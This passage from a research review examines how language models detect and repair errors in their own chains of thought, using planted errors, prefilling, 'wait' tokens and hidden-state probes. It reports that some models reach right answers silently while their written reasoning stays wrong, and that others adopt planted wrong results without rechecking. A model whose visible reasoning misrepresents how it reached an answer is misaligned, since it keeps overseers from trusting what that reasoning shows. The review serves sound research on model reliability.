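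However, this calculation probably underestimates detection. Llama reached the right answer from 13.4% of its wrong steps when Theron left its own percentages in place. In some of these cases it may have detected the error without lowering its confidence, and in others it may have reached the right answer by luck.

The models were also poor at repairing errors. After the same explicit sentence, 13.3% of Mistral's continuations reached a correct answer, as did 43.0% of Phi-4's, the highest rate for any model with the ordinary prompt. More than half of the errors would therefore have remained even with perfect detection, although each model had solved all of these problems on other attempts.

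Experiments on finished answers give similar results for older models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers to four-option multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. The models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, which is good evidence that they detected errors, but their scores barely moved. The team then told the models which answers were wrong. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 got 41.3% right, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large did worse than guessing, at 16.8% and 17.1%.

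Telling a model exactly where its error is doesn't necessarily help much. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when it was told only that they were wrong. Marking the suspicious steps or phrases raised this to between 19% and 20%, nearly as high as marking the true errors. Bad locations can make models correct fewer errors. When Li gave models their own guesses about where they had gone wrong, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with its own hints and 5 without, too small a difference to mean much.

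A stronger reasoning model did much better in *Reasoning Jury*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and a panel of other models flagged faults in 877 of them. When Nemotron retried these problems with the faulty steps marked, 71.2% of its answers were correct. An explanation of each fault and its severity raised this to 76.2%, so knowing what was wrong helped more than knowing only where the fault was. Some of the flagged solutions may already have ended in the right answer, so these percentages may include answers that didn't need repair.

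The small models that Theron tested were therefore probably limited more by detection than by repair, but they would have needed better repair too. The result may not apply to reasoning models, which locate mistakes in finished chains far better than GPT-4 did and learn in training to reconsider their work. None of these experiments measured both detection and repair in a strong reasoning model as it made its own mistakes.

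## Planting errors in the reasoning

A strong model makes few mistakes on ordinary problems, and researchers have to find each one before they can study what the model does next, so planting a mistake is much quicker. An experimenter takes a chain of thought, makes one step wrong, and deletes everything after it. The experimenter then puts the altered text at the start of the model's response, a technique called *prefilling*, and lets the model continue. The model continues from the same text as if it had made the mistake itself. In the pencil problem, the experimenter would supply the chain up to 144 − 58 = 96.

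The model may then correct the error openly, reach the right answer silently, or fail. Yee and colleagues told open and silent recoveries apart by hand, but many later studies score only the final answer and so count the two together. (Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in 2023 for another purpose, to test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps.)

Recovery rates in these experiments range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of the variation depends on whether the model was trained to reason, and much of the rest depends on the kind of error planted.

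### The same mistake from the user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason on three sets of errors. The simplest set pairs easy questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, with wrong answers, such as "The answer is 3." For a harder set, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The most realistic set has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, containing real errors made by a language model.

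Each model was given every error twice. In one version, the error was in the model's own response, which the model then continued. In the other, the same words were in the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error was | Simple questions | GSM8K problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
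| In the model's own response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (success on errors in the model's response) / (success on errors in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 1.9% of the GSM8K errors in its own response and 65.2% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97.1%. The average blind spot over models and sets was 64.5%. This figure is the relative gap between the two recovery rates, not the share of errors the models failed to recover from. That share was 81.7% for GSM8K errors in the models' own responses. Models varied widely in how often they corrected simple errors in their own responses. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of them, while Qwen3-32B,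 with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

A model that corrects an error in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it in its own response, so Tsui concludes that the ability is present but inactive. That seems right, but the cause may be where the error appears in the conversation rather than the model treating the error as its own. The model has to write a reply after a user's message, but it can stop after "The answer is 3." in its own response, as it does in Tsui's example. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label on the text from the effect of its position in the conversation.

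Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Of the four parts of self-monitoring, the experimenter supplied the interruption, and the models carried out most of the other three. But every case in these sets contained an error, so the result doesn't show how many correct steps the models would have spoiled after a "Wait". Theron's experiments with inserted doubt suggest that this harm can be large.

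Tsui also looked for the gap inside two small models by measuring the average difference in hidden states between errors in the user's message and the same errors in the model's own response. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states towards those for errors in the user's message raised its success on GSM8K errors in its own response from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

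The blind spot probably comes from training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that could mark a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the collection with a median of 30, the model corrected 36.3% of GSM8K errors in its own response, up from 1.9%. Its blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%, partly because it became worse at correcting the user's errors. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

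### Recovery within one response

Silver, Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used Llama 3.1 405B to plant an error, and then had the original model finish the solution. The errors included changing "1.5" to "15" and "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". MATH-500, the second test in the table, is a set of competition problems. QwQ and R1 are the two reasoning models.

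| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
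| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues describe self-correction as robust across these models. That fits R1 but overstates the results for the three smallest models, which recovered on GSM8K about one time in ten. The five models without trained reasoning averaged 23% there, close to the 18% in Tsui's study. The two studies differ mainly in what they compare these rates with. Tsui uses the 88% that models achieve when the user makes the mistake. Silver and colleagues use earlier reports that models can hardly correct themselves, and by that standard it is notable that a model such as Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, sometimes interrupts its reasoning to correct a discount from 50% to 30%.

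The kind of error explains some of the remaining difference. Qwen 2.5 72B, which both studies tested, recovered from 54.0% of the planted errors on MATH-500 but only 15.4% of the genuine model errors in Tsui's set of harder mathematics. The genuine errors probably came from harder problems, which would account for part of this gap. They were also plausible enough for a language model to generate, whereas a planted error such as a misplaced decimal point often contradicts the question.

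QwQ recovered less often when another model had written the opening. Its success on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's hardly changed. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ begins its usual self-checking only after text in a familiar style.

### Disturbing a chain at fixed points

Style mattered in a much larger experiment too. In addition to testing whether reasoning models could locate mistakes in finished chains, von Recum and colleagues altered the chains of nine open reasoning models at points 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. They made seven kinds of change:

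- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters scattered through a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic

Each model continued each altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the change. The two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, with the model adding some reasoning of its own after each one. The smallest model, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. However, the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so they knew every model could reach the answer.

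Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued altered chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the small model recovered in 67.1% when it continued QwQ's.

The models expressed doubt in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed chains. This share jumped immediately after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose a little even after a correct step written by another model. In one such case, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. So the models seem to express doubt partly in response to unexpected text, before determining whether anything is wrong.

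Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hedging, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Early paraphrases shortened most models' chains by about 60%. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including adding wrong steps or false facts, even though the paraphrased steps were correct. A model that imitates the confident tone of its prefix can apparently also become less likely to check its reasoning.

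Appending "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate on logic problems by less than one percentage point on average. The same word helped Tsui's models far more, presumably because they rarely interrupted themselves without it.

### A wrong result below correct working

Reasoning models are more easily misled when the working is right and only its result is wrong. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) asked R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly gave 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one digit of this result to get 159,973,389,714,262, then gave R1 the question again with the altered text as its "previous thought". R1 worked through the multiplication correctly up to the last addition, where the two numbers sum to the true product, but wrote the altered figure as their total.

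Cui and colleagues call this *compromising thought*. On six word problems with one altered digit, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, two other Chinese reasoning models, always adopted the digit, while OpenAI's o3-mini never did. R1 adopted it on three problems and stopped without giving an answer on the other three. On the three problems R1 answered, its reasoning time fell from 74 to 150 seconds originally to 14 to 18 seconds, while o3-mini's rose. R1 evidently confirmed the supplied result instead of working it out again.

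Six problems are far too few for a reliable rate, and the altered text was in the prompt, as in the experiments on wrong drafts, rather than in the model's own response. In the arithmetic tests, though, the models resisted errors better as the researchers altered more digits, and one model rejected a total because it was $3,000 away from its own. This makes sense, because a model that only checks whether a result looks about right will miss one wrong digit among fifteen.

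### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought in a separate section, then a shorter answer for the user. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored the two parts separately in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* and found that explicit corrections couldn't explain many of the models' recoveries from planted errors.

One problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought that contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16, and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its answer to the user, it then correctly wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs remain, and that she makes $18, without mentioning the earlier 6 or $20.

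Phan and colleagues planted one such error in the reasoning for each GSM8K problem and tested three Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In 55–78% of cases, depending on the model, the final answer was right even though the reasoning ended in a wrong result. The models corrected the error in the reasoning itself in fewer than 6% of cases. On MATH-500, they gave a right answer after reasoning that ended in a wrong result in 41–59% of cases.

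Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH-500 cases, and recovered silently in only 20.1% of the GSM8K cases. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't guarantee that it will correct errors openly. Someone who read only the R1 models' reasoning would expect far more wrong answers than the models gave.

Phan and colleagues think the models detect the error without mentioning it. They tested two other explanations: that the models had memorised the answers, or that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh. The table gives the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K under each condition.

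| Model | Standard test | Problems with new numbers | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | Reasoning ended at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1 8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1 14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1 32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

The new numbers rule out memorised answers as the main cause. The other conditions are less decisive. With the question hidden, the models had only the faulty reasoning to work from, so they can't have ignored it. But it still included the facts that Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4. A model could add these again and get 7 without noticing that an earlier line gave 6. The last column fits this explanation well. When the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the error, the models had to do the rest of the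 working in the answer, and they did it correctly about as often as before or more often.

Results for natural errors are consistent with this. Without a planted error, the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter R1 model ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. The final answer corrected that result on 1.9% of all problems, or about one in nine of the faulty cases. For the other models, and on MATH-500, the share corrected ranged from none to about one in eleven. Recalculating 3 + 4 fixes a planted error, but a model that has misread a question will probably misread it again. The comparison with planted errors isn't exact, because these figures exclude any natural errors that the models had already corrected in their reasoning.

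### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for a sign of hidden detection in the network. They collected pairs of runs on 1,000 training questions, one with a planted error and a silent recovery, the other with correct reasoning throughout. Both ended in the right answer. For each run, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer, and then took the mean difference between the two kinds of run:

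v = average of (h with recovery − h without an error)

They call v the *critique vector*. Among the tokens it makes more likely, "Wait" and "however" ranked high for the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" ranked high for Qwen3-4B.

A probe could distinguish the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but it might only have been detecting the error in the prefix. The researchers therefore tested it on runs in which the models had failed to recover. If it detected only errors, it should label nearly all of these runs as recoveries, and if it detected only recovery, it should label almost none. In the standard test, it labelled 64–68% of them as recoveries, compared with at least 98% of the real ones, so it was probably detecting both errors and recovery.

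Steering gives better evidence that the vector is related to checking. Adding the vector made the models about five percentage points better at finding errors in other solutions on one test, and subtracting it made them worse. With planted GSM8K errors, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Using the network's internal representation of the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect. On ordinary problems, however, the gains were mostly small, and Qwen3-4B sometimes became more likely to reject correct solutions.

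The vector can't show when a model registers an error, because it comes from the tokens of the answer, where the model is already writing the corrected working, not from the point where it first read 3 + 4 = 6.

### Whether models notice that someone has edited their reasoning

If models could tell that an experimenter had altered their reasoning, they might check it more carefully than usual, and tests with planted errors would then overstate how well they monitor their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could detect such changes. They edited half of the chains, warned the models that an edit was possible, and asked whether one had been made.

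The models were usually only a little more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, and the difference was often too small to rule out chance. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain or replaced the whole chain with another model's. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models also did about as well on another model's reasoning as on their own.

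This isn't evidence of poor error-checking, because the researchers didn't design any of the edits (paraphrases, deletions, irrelevant insertions and whole replacements) as mistakes. A model that checks every calculation perfectly could still miss a paraphrase, since the meaning hasn't changed. When Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was, the models found an irrelevant step in 42.5–89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but a paraphrased or missing step in fewer than one in ten.

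The result also helps to interpret the blind spot that Tsui reported. If models can barely distinguish their own reasoning from another model's, recognising their own writing is unlikely to be why they leave their own errors uncorrected. The markers that divide a conversation into turns are a more plausible cause.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Before a model reads the planted 6 in 3 + 4 = 6, it has already computed a high probability for 7, and its later computations can use the mismatch. A natural error is usually a token that the model itself gave a fair probability, so there is less of a mismatch to detect.

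Tsui's study tests this difference directly. It took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message, where the models had easily corrected planted errors. Across the sources of errors, the models corrected only about 4–11%. Even without the olympiad-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 12.4% of its own errors, compared with 65.2% of the planted errors on GSM8K. The problems were not the same, and errors that a model has already failed to correct are likely to be difficult ones. Still, the gap is so large that a recovery rate for planted errors is a poor guide to the rate for natural ones. Tsui also warns against treating the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

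Planted errors are also often simpler than the ones models make themselves. Changing a digit or an operation leaves the plan of the solution intact, so a model can fix the error by redoing one line. If the approach is wrong, the model may have to start over.

In other ways, planting an error can make recovery harder. An opening in an unfamiliar style can keep a model such as QwQ from starting its usual checks, and the planted error may put the model in a position it would rarely reach by itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that a better test would plant wrong tokens that the model itself considers likely, since these would better match what the model would write itself. They couldn't produce such tokens because the commercial services they used to run the models didn't show token probabilities.

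## What reasoning models do when they write "wait"

Researchers know where an error is when they plant it, but in an unaltered chain of thought they have to work out whether a "wait" follows a real mistake or a correct step. Most of the reflection they have found leaves the answer unchanged. Traces with more backtracking tend to end in wrong answers, but the backtracking may not be the cause, because models backtrack more when a problem is hard or their reasoning has already gone wrong.

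### The "aha moment"

When R1-Zero broke off an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait", DeepSeek's researchers called it an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work through reinforcement learning alone. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether the habit predated that training. Its team gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some responses. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but responses containing them weren't necessarily more accurate.

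A model can also improve without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways without exclaiming about it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. Most models that do write "wait" seem to have learned it from their training data, so a rise in its frequency is weak evidence of a new ability.

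### What happens after the first pass

Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o divide 400 R1 traces, 100 for each of four kinds of task, into stages to measure how much R1 writes in its first attempt and how much in reconsidering it. They also inspected the results themselves. The amount R1 wrote to restate the problem was about the same across tasks, as was the amount it wrote for its final decision. The traces differed in length mainly because of how much R1 wrote while reconsidering its first attempt.

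R1's first attempt was usually the longest part. Later rounds tended to get shorter, with an occasional long one in which R1 tried a new approach. In the short rounds, it either dropped a new idea unfinished or went back over an old one, which the researchers call *rumination*. For example, R1 derived the wrong answer 240 to the round-table seating problem in round 2 and again in round 13.

R1 ruminated more on harder problems, as measured by how often it repeated five-word sequences. But in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that an updated version of R1 stated complete answers less often on AIME 2025 (3.0 times per trace) than on the much easier MATH-500 (6.3 times). These results are compatible, because a model can go over its steps many times on a hard problem before it has any answer to check.

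### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a trace stated an answer, and a program compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the reflections between consecutive answers were confirmations, in which a right answer stayed right or the model repeated the same wrong one. Usually, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

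Reflection is more useful than the 2% figure suggests, because most first answers were already right and couldn't be corrected. Averaged over the five sets, the updated R1's share of wrong answers fell from 10.9% at its first answer to 9.4% at the end, or by about one seventh. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 18.8% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth. These figures are net of any right answers that the models changed to wrong ones. Reflection sometimes lowered accuracy overall. On one set, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output fell from 92.8% to 90.7%.

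The reduction was much larger on easy problems than on hard ones:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Qwen3-8B, final answer | Updated R1, first answer | Updated R1, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Olympiad problems | 72.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |

On MATH-500, both models' final answers had about two thirds fewer errors than their first answers. On AIME 2025, the reduction was 9% for Qwen3-8B and 3% for R1. Some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may be measurement errors. Human checkers rejected about 6% of a sample of the marked answers, and if the marking model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the trace would appear to start with an error and then correct it.

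Stopping the reasoning early gives a more direct estimate of what reflection contributes. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and it used 29.9% fewer tokens. Both conditions used the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain the loss.

None of this measures corrections made before the first answer, such as catching the 96 in the pencil problem. On hard problems, where the first answer comes late, a model may do much of its useful backtracking before that point.

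### Why harder problems distort the comparison

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of approach in over a million reasoning traces. They sampled the traces from small Qwen and Llama models at many stages of reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. GPT-4o found a change of approach in 6.31% of the traces. The smallest model produced 723,200 of the traces, and it reached the right answer in 2.57% of those with a change of approach and 16.44% of those without one.

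A gap like this could arise even if changing approach had no effect. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to an easy problem and 100 to a hard one. Whether or not it backtracks, it is right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 20% of the time on the hard one, but it backtracks in 20 of the easy problem's solutions and 80 of the hard one's.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
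| With backtracking | 18 of 20 right | 16 of 80 right | 34 of 100 right |
| Without backtracking | 72 of 80 right | 4 of 20 right | 76 of 100 right |

Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it affects both how often the model backtracks and how often it fails. As a result, the last column alone makes backtracking appear to cut accuracy by more than half.

This explains much of the gap that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro first report. About 83% of the smallest model's changes of approach came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether or not it changed approach. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, using a regression with a separate term for each problem, that gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. On the crosswords, traces with a change were 10.5 points more accurate overall, but only 3.3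 points more accurate when compared with traces of the same problem, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The remaining gap on mathematics is good evidence that changes of approach seldom saved these small models from a wrong answer. This finding may not apply to stronger models, since the smallest one tested solved only about a third of the problems. The paper also includes R1, but it reports R1's rate of changes as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so the comparison with R1 is weak evidence.

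When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told the smallest model to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, about 23% of the wrong answers became right (50,574) and about 23% of the right answers became wrong (23,500). Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, a model that started above about 50% would have lost accuracy. Because the model was told to reconsider, this result doesn't show what an unprompted "wait" would achieve.

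### Comparing traces of the same problem

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, planned their study around the confounder. Ten reasoning models each wrote 16 traces for every one of 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions. For each trace, the researchers measured a property x, such as its length, and subtracted the average for that model's traces on the same question:

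x′ = x − (average of x for the question)

They did the same with correctness, counted as 1 or 0, and then correlated the two differences. A hard question with long traces therefore no longer makes longer traces look less accurate. The correlation measures whether longer traces are wrong more often than shorter ones for the same question.

For most models they were. Answers with a larger share of checking and revisiting also tended to be less accurate, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics. The most consistent predictor of accuracy was the *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps in branches the model later abandoned. A higher fraction was associated with lower accuracy in all ten models and on both kinds of question. When Feng and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was about 5–13% higher than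 with a random pick.

This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but the model may still have gone further wrong in one trace than in another. A trace that has gone wrong contains more to revise, so backtracking could accompany failure without causing it. To test whether failed branches themselves lower accuracy, the researchers took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue. They then repeated this with the branch deleted or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

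| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch keeps influencing a model after the model backtracks, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for wrong drafts. But every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting any late stretch might have removed a mistake. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the failed branches.

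Researchers can also follow a model's prospects within a single trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the *potential* of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there:

potential at token t = P(right answer | question and first t tokens)

They estimated it by having the model continue 128 times from the same point and counting how many continuations reached the right answer. The problem's difficulty can't distort this measure, because the points being compared all come from one attempt at the same problem.

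The potential rose and fell much more than one might expect, even in traces that ended in the right answer. On AIME 2024 problems that the models only sometimes solved, 18% of the successful traces from Qwen3-32B contained a sharp drop, as did 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These drops often came when the model pursued a promising approach that failed. The model went wrong on its own and still recovered, which is better evidence of natural repair than any count of "wait". But these figures cover only successful traces, so they don't measure how likely a model is to recover after a drop.

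### Early repairs and late clusters

The timing of a model's backtracking may matter as much as how often it happens. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, then scored every line for how strongly it signalled a reversal. The researchers counted lines above a threshold as backtracks and grouped backtracks into a *burst* when each began within 500 words of the previous one.

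At a moderate threshold, backtracking appeared in about 93–96% of correct traces and almost every wrong one. The clearest difference was in the last twentieth of the AIME 2024 traces, where 4–5% of lines were backtracks if the answer was right and 21–25% if it was wrong. Wrong traces also averaged nearly five bursts of two or more backtracks, while correct ones averaged fewer than two. The same pattern appeared in two other models and on other tests, though it was weaker on science questions.

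Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is compatible with success, while late clusters of repairs are a sign of failure. The evidence for early repair is weaker than it looks because wrong traces are also much longer. On AIME 2024, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, but the median lengths were 5,752 and 14,898 words. Relative to these medians, the first backtrack came about a third of the way through a correct trace and a fifth of the way through a wrong one. Feng and colleagues compared traces of the same question and found that how far into a trace the first failed step came had little or no relation to accuracy.

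Comparing traces at the same relative position, such as the last twentieth of each, corrects for length but not for difficulty. The main analysis pools all the problems, so correct traces come mostly from the easier ones. With 100 traces for each problem, correct and incorrect traces could have been compared within the same problem.

Early bursts of backtracking also predicted failure poorly. Rezazadeh and Davoodi built a filter from the amount, timing and clustering of backtracking, and applied it after 2,000 words. It discarded 21.7% of the AIME 2024 traces, but accuracy on the rest was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.2% for all traces. With complete traces, a burst-based filter raised accuracy to 77.8%, but keeping only traces of up to 10,000 words raised it to 82.9% and discarded fewer traces. Late clusters may therefore show that the model is still stuck but add little information beyond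 the length of the trace.

### Doubt as the useful part

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that the word "wait" matters only because it usually comes with an expression of uncertainty. A model can go wrong without any contradiction appearing in its text, which leaves it nothing to react to. If it writes that it is unsure, it can take that doubt into account when generating later tokens.

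To test whether doubt alone helps, researchers took failed traces from two Qwen3 base models, which rarely correct themselves, and cut them off at four points between 20% and 90% of the way through. They then added a short phrase, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", and had the model continue. About 15% of the failed traces recovered, although the phrase contained no information about the error. Without a phrase, recovery fell almost to zero when the model continued from the 90% point. "Wait" worked only slightly better than "Hmm", which supports the view that the particular word is unimportant. But the experiment used only failed traces, so it couldn't measure how much doubt harms correct reasoning, which Theron found to be a large effect for some models.

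Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough. Let H₀ be the model's uncertainty about the answer at the start, measured as entropy. Suppose that each expression of doubt reduces the uncertainty by at least δ as long as it is above a level η, and that the model writes one with a probability of at least ρ at every step. The expected number of steps needed to reach η is then at most

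(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

The bound depends on the assumption that doubt always helps, which is the point in dispute. It also concerns how certain the model is, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer.

Most unprompted doubts arose when the reasoning was correct. Kim and colleagues studied corrections in four reasoning models that began with a suspicion when no error was yet visible. On average, only 24.4% of these came when the model was on a wrong path, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They argue that unreliable doubt is still better than none when an error has left no visible trace.

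Removing expressions of doubt lowered performance. Two larger models trained on R1's output performed around 10% worse when the researchers blocked nine words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", even though the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. When Kim and colleagues retrained one of these models on 800 of its own correct solutions written without doubt, it solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, down from 24. Some of that loss may come from the retraining itself, because retraining on 800 solutions full of doubt also made some models worse.

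The 24.4% figure depends on GPT-5's judgment of which paths were wrong, and such judgments can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences that the open model OLMo-3 wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one language model's labels. A second model's results were close to the experts'.

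Kou and colleagues therefore tested the word without a judge. They gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

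d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" had become a better sign of error, although the model also wrote it more often after correct steps.

Even after reinforcement learning, if one step in 20 were wrong, only 13% of OLMo-3's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% before.

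## Signals of error inside the network

Models often write "wait" after correct steps, so the word is a poor guide to what they have detected. Their hidden states contain more information. Researchers can often use these states to tell whether an answer is right, sometimes before the model has written it, and can change them to make the model backtrack more or less. But the patterns known to trigger backtracking seem to follow the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

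### Reading mistakes from hidden states

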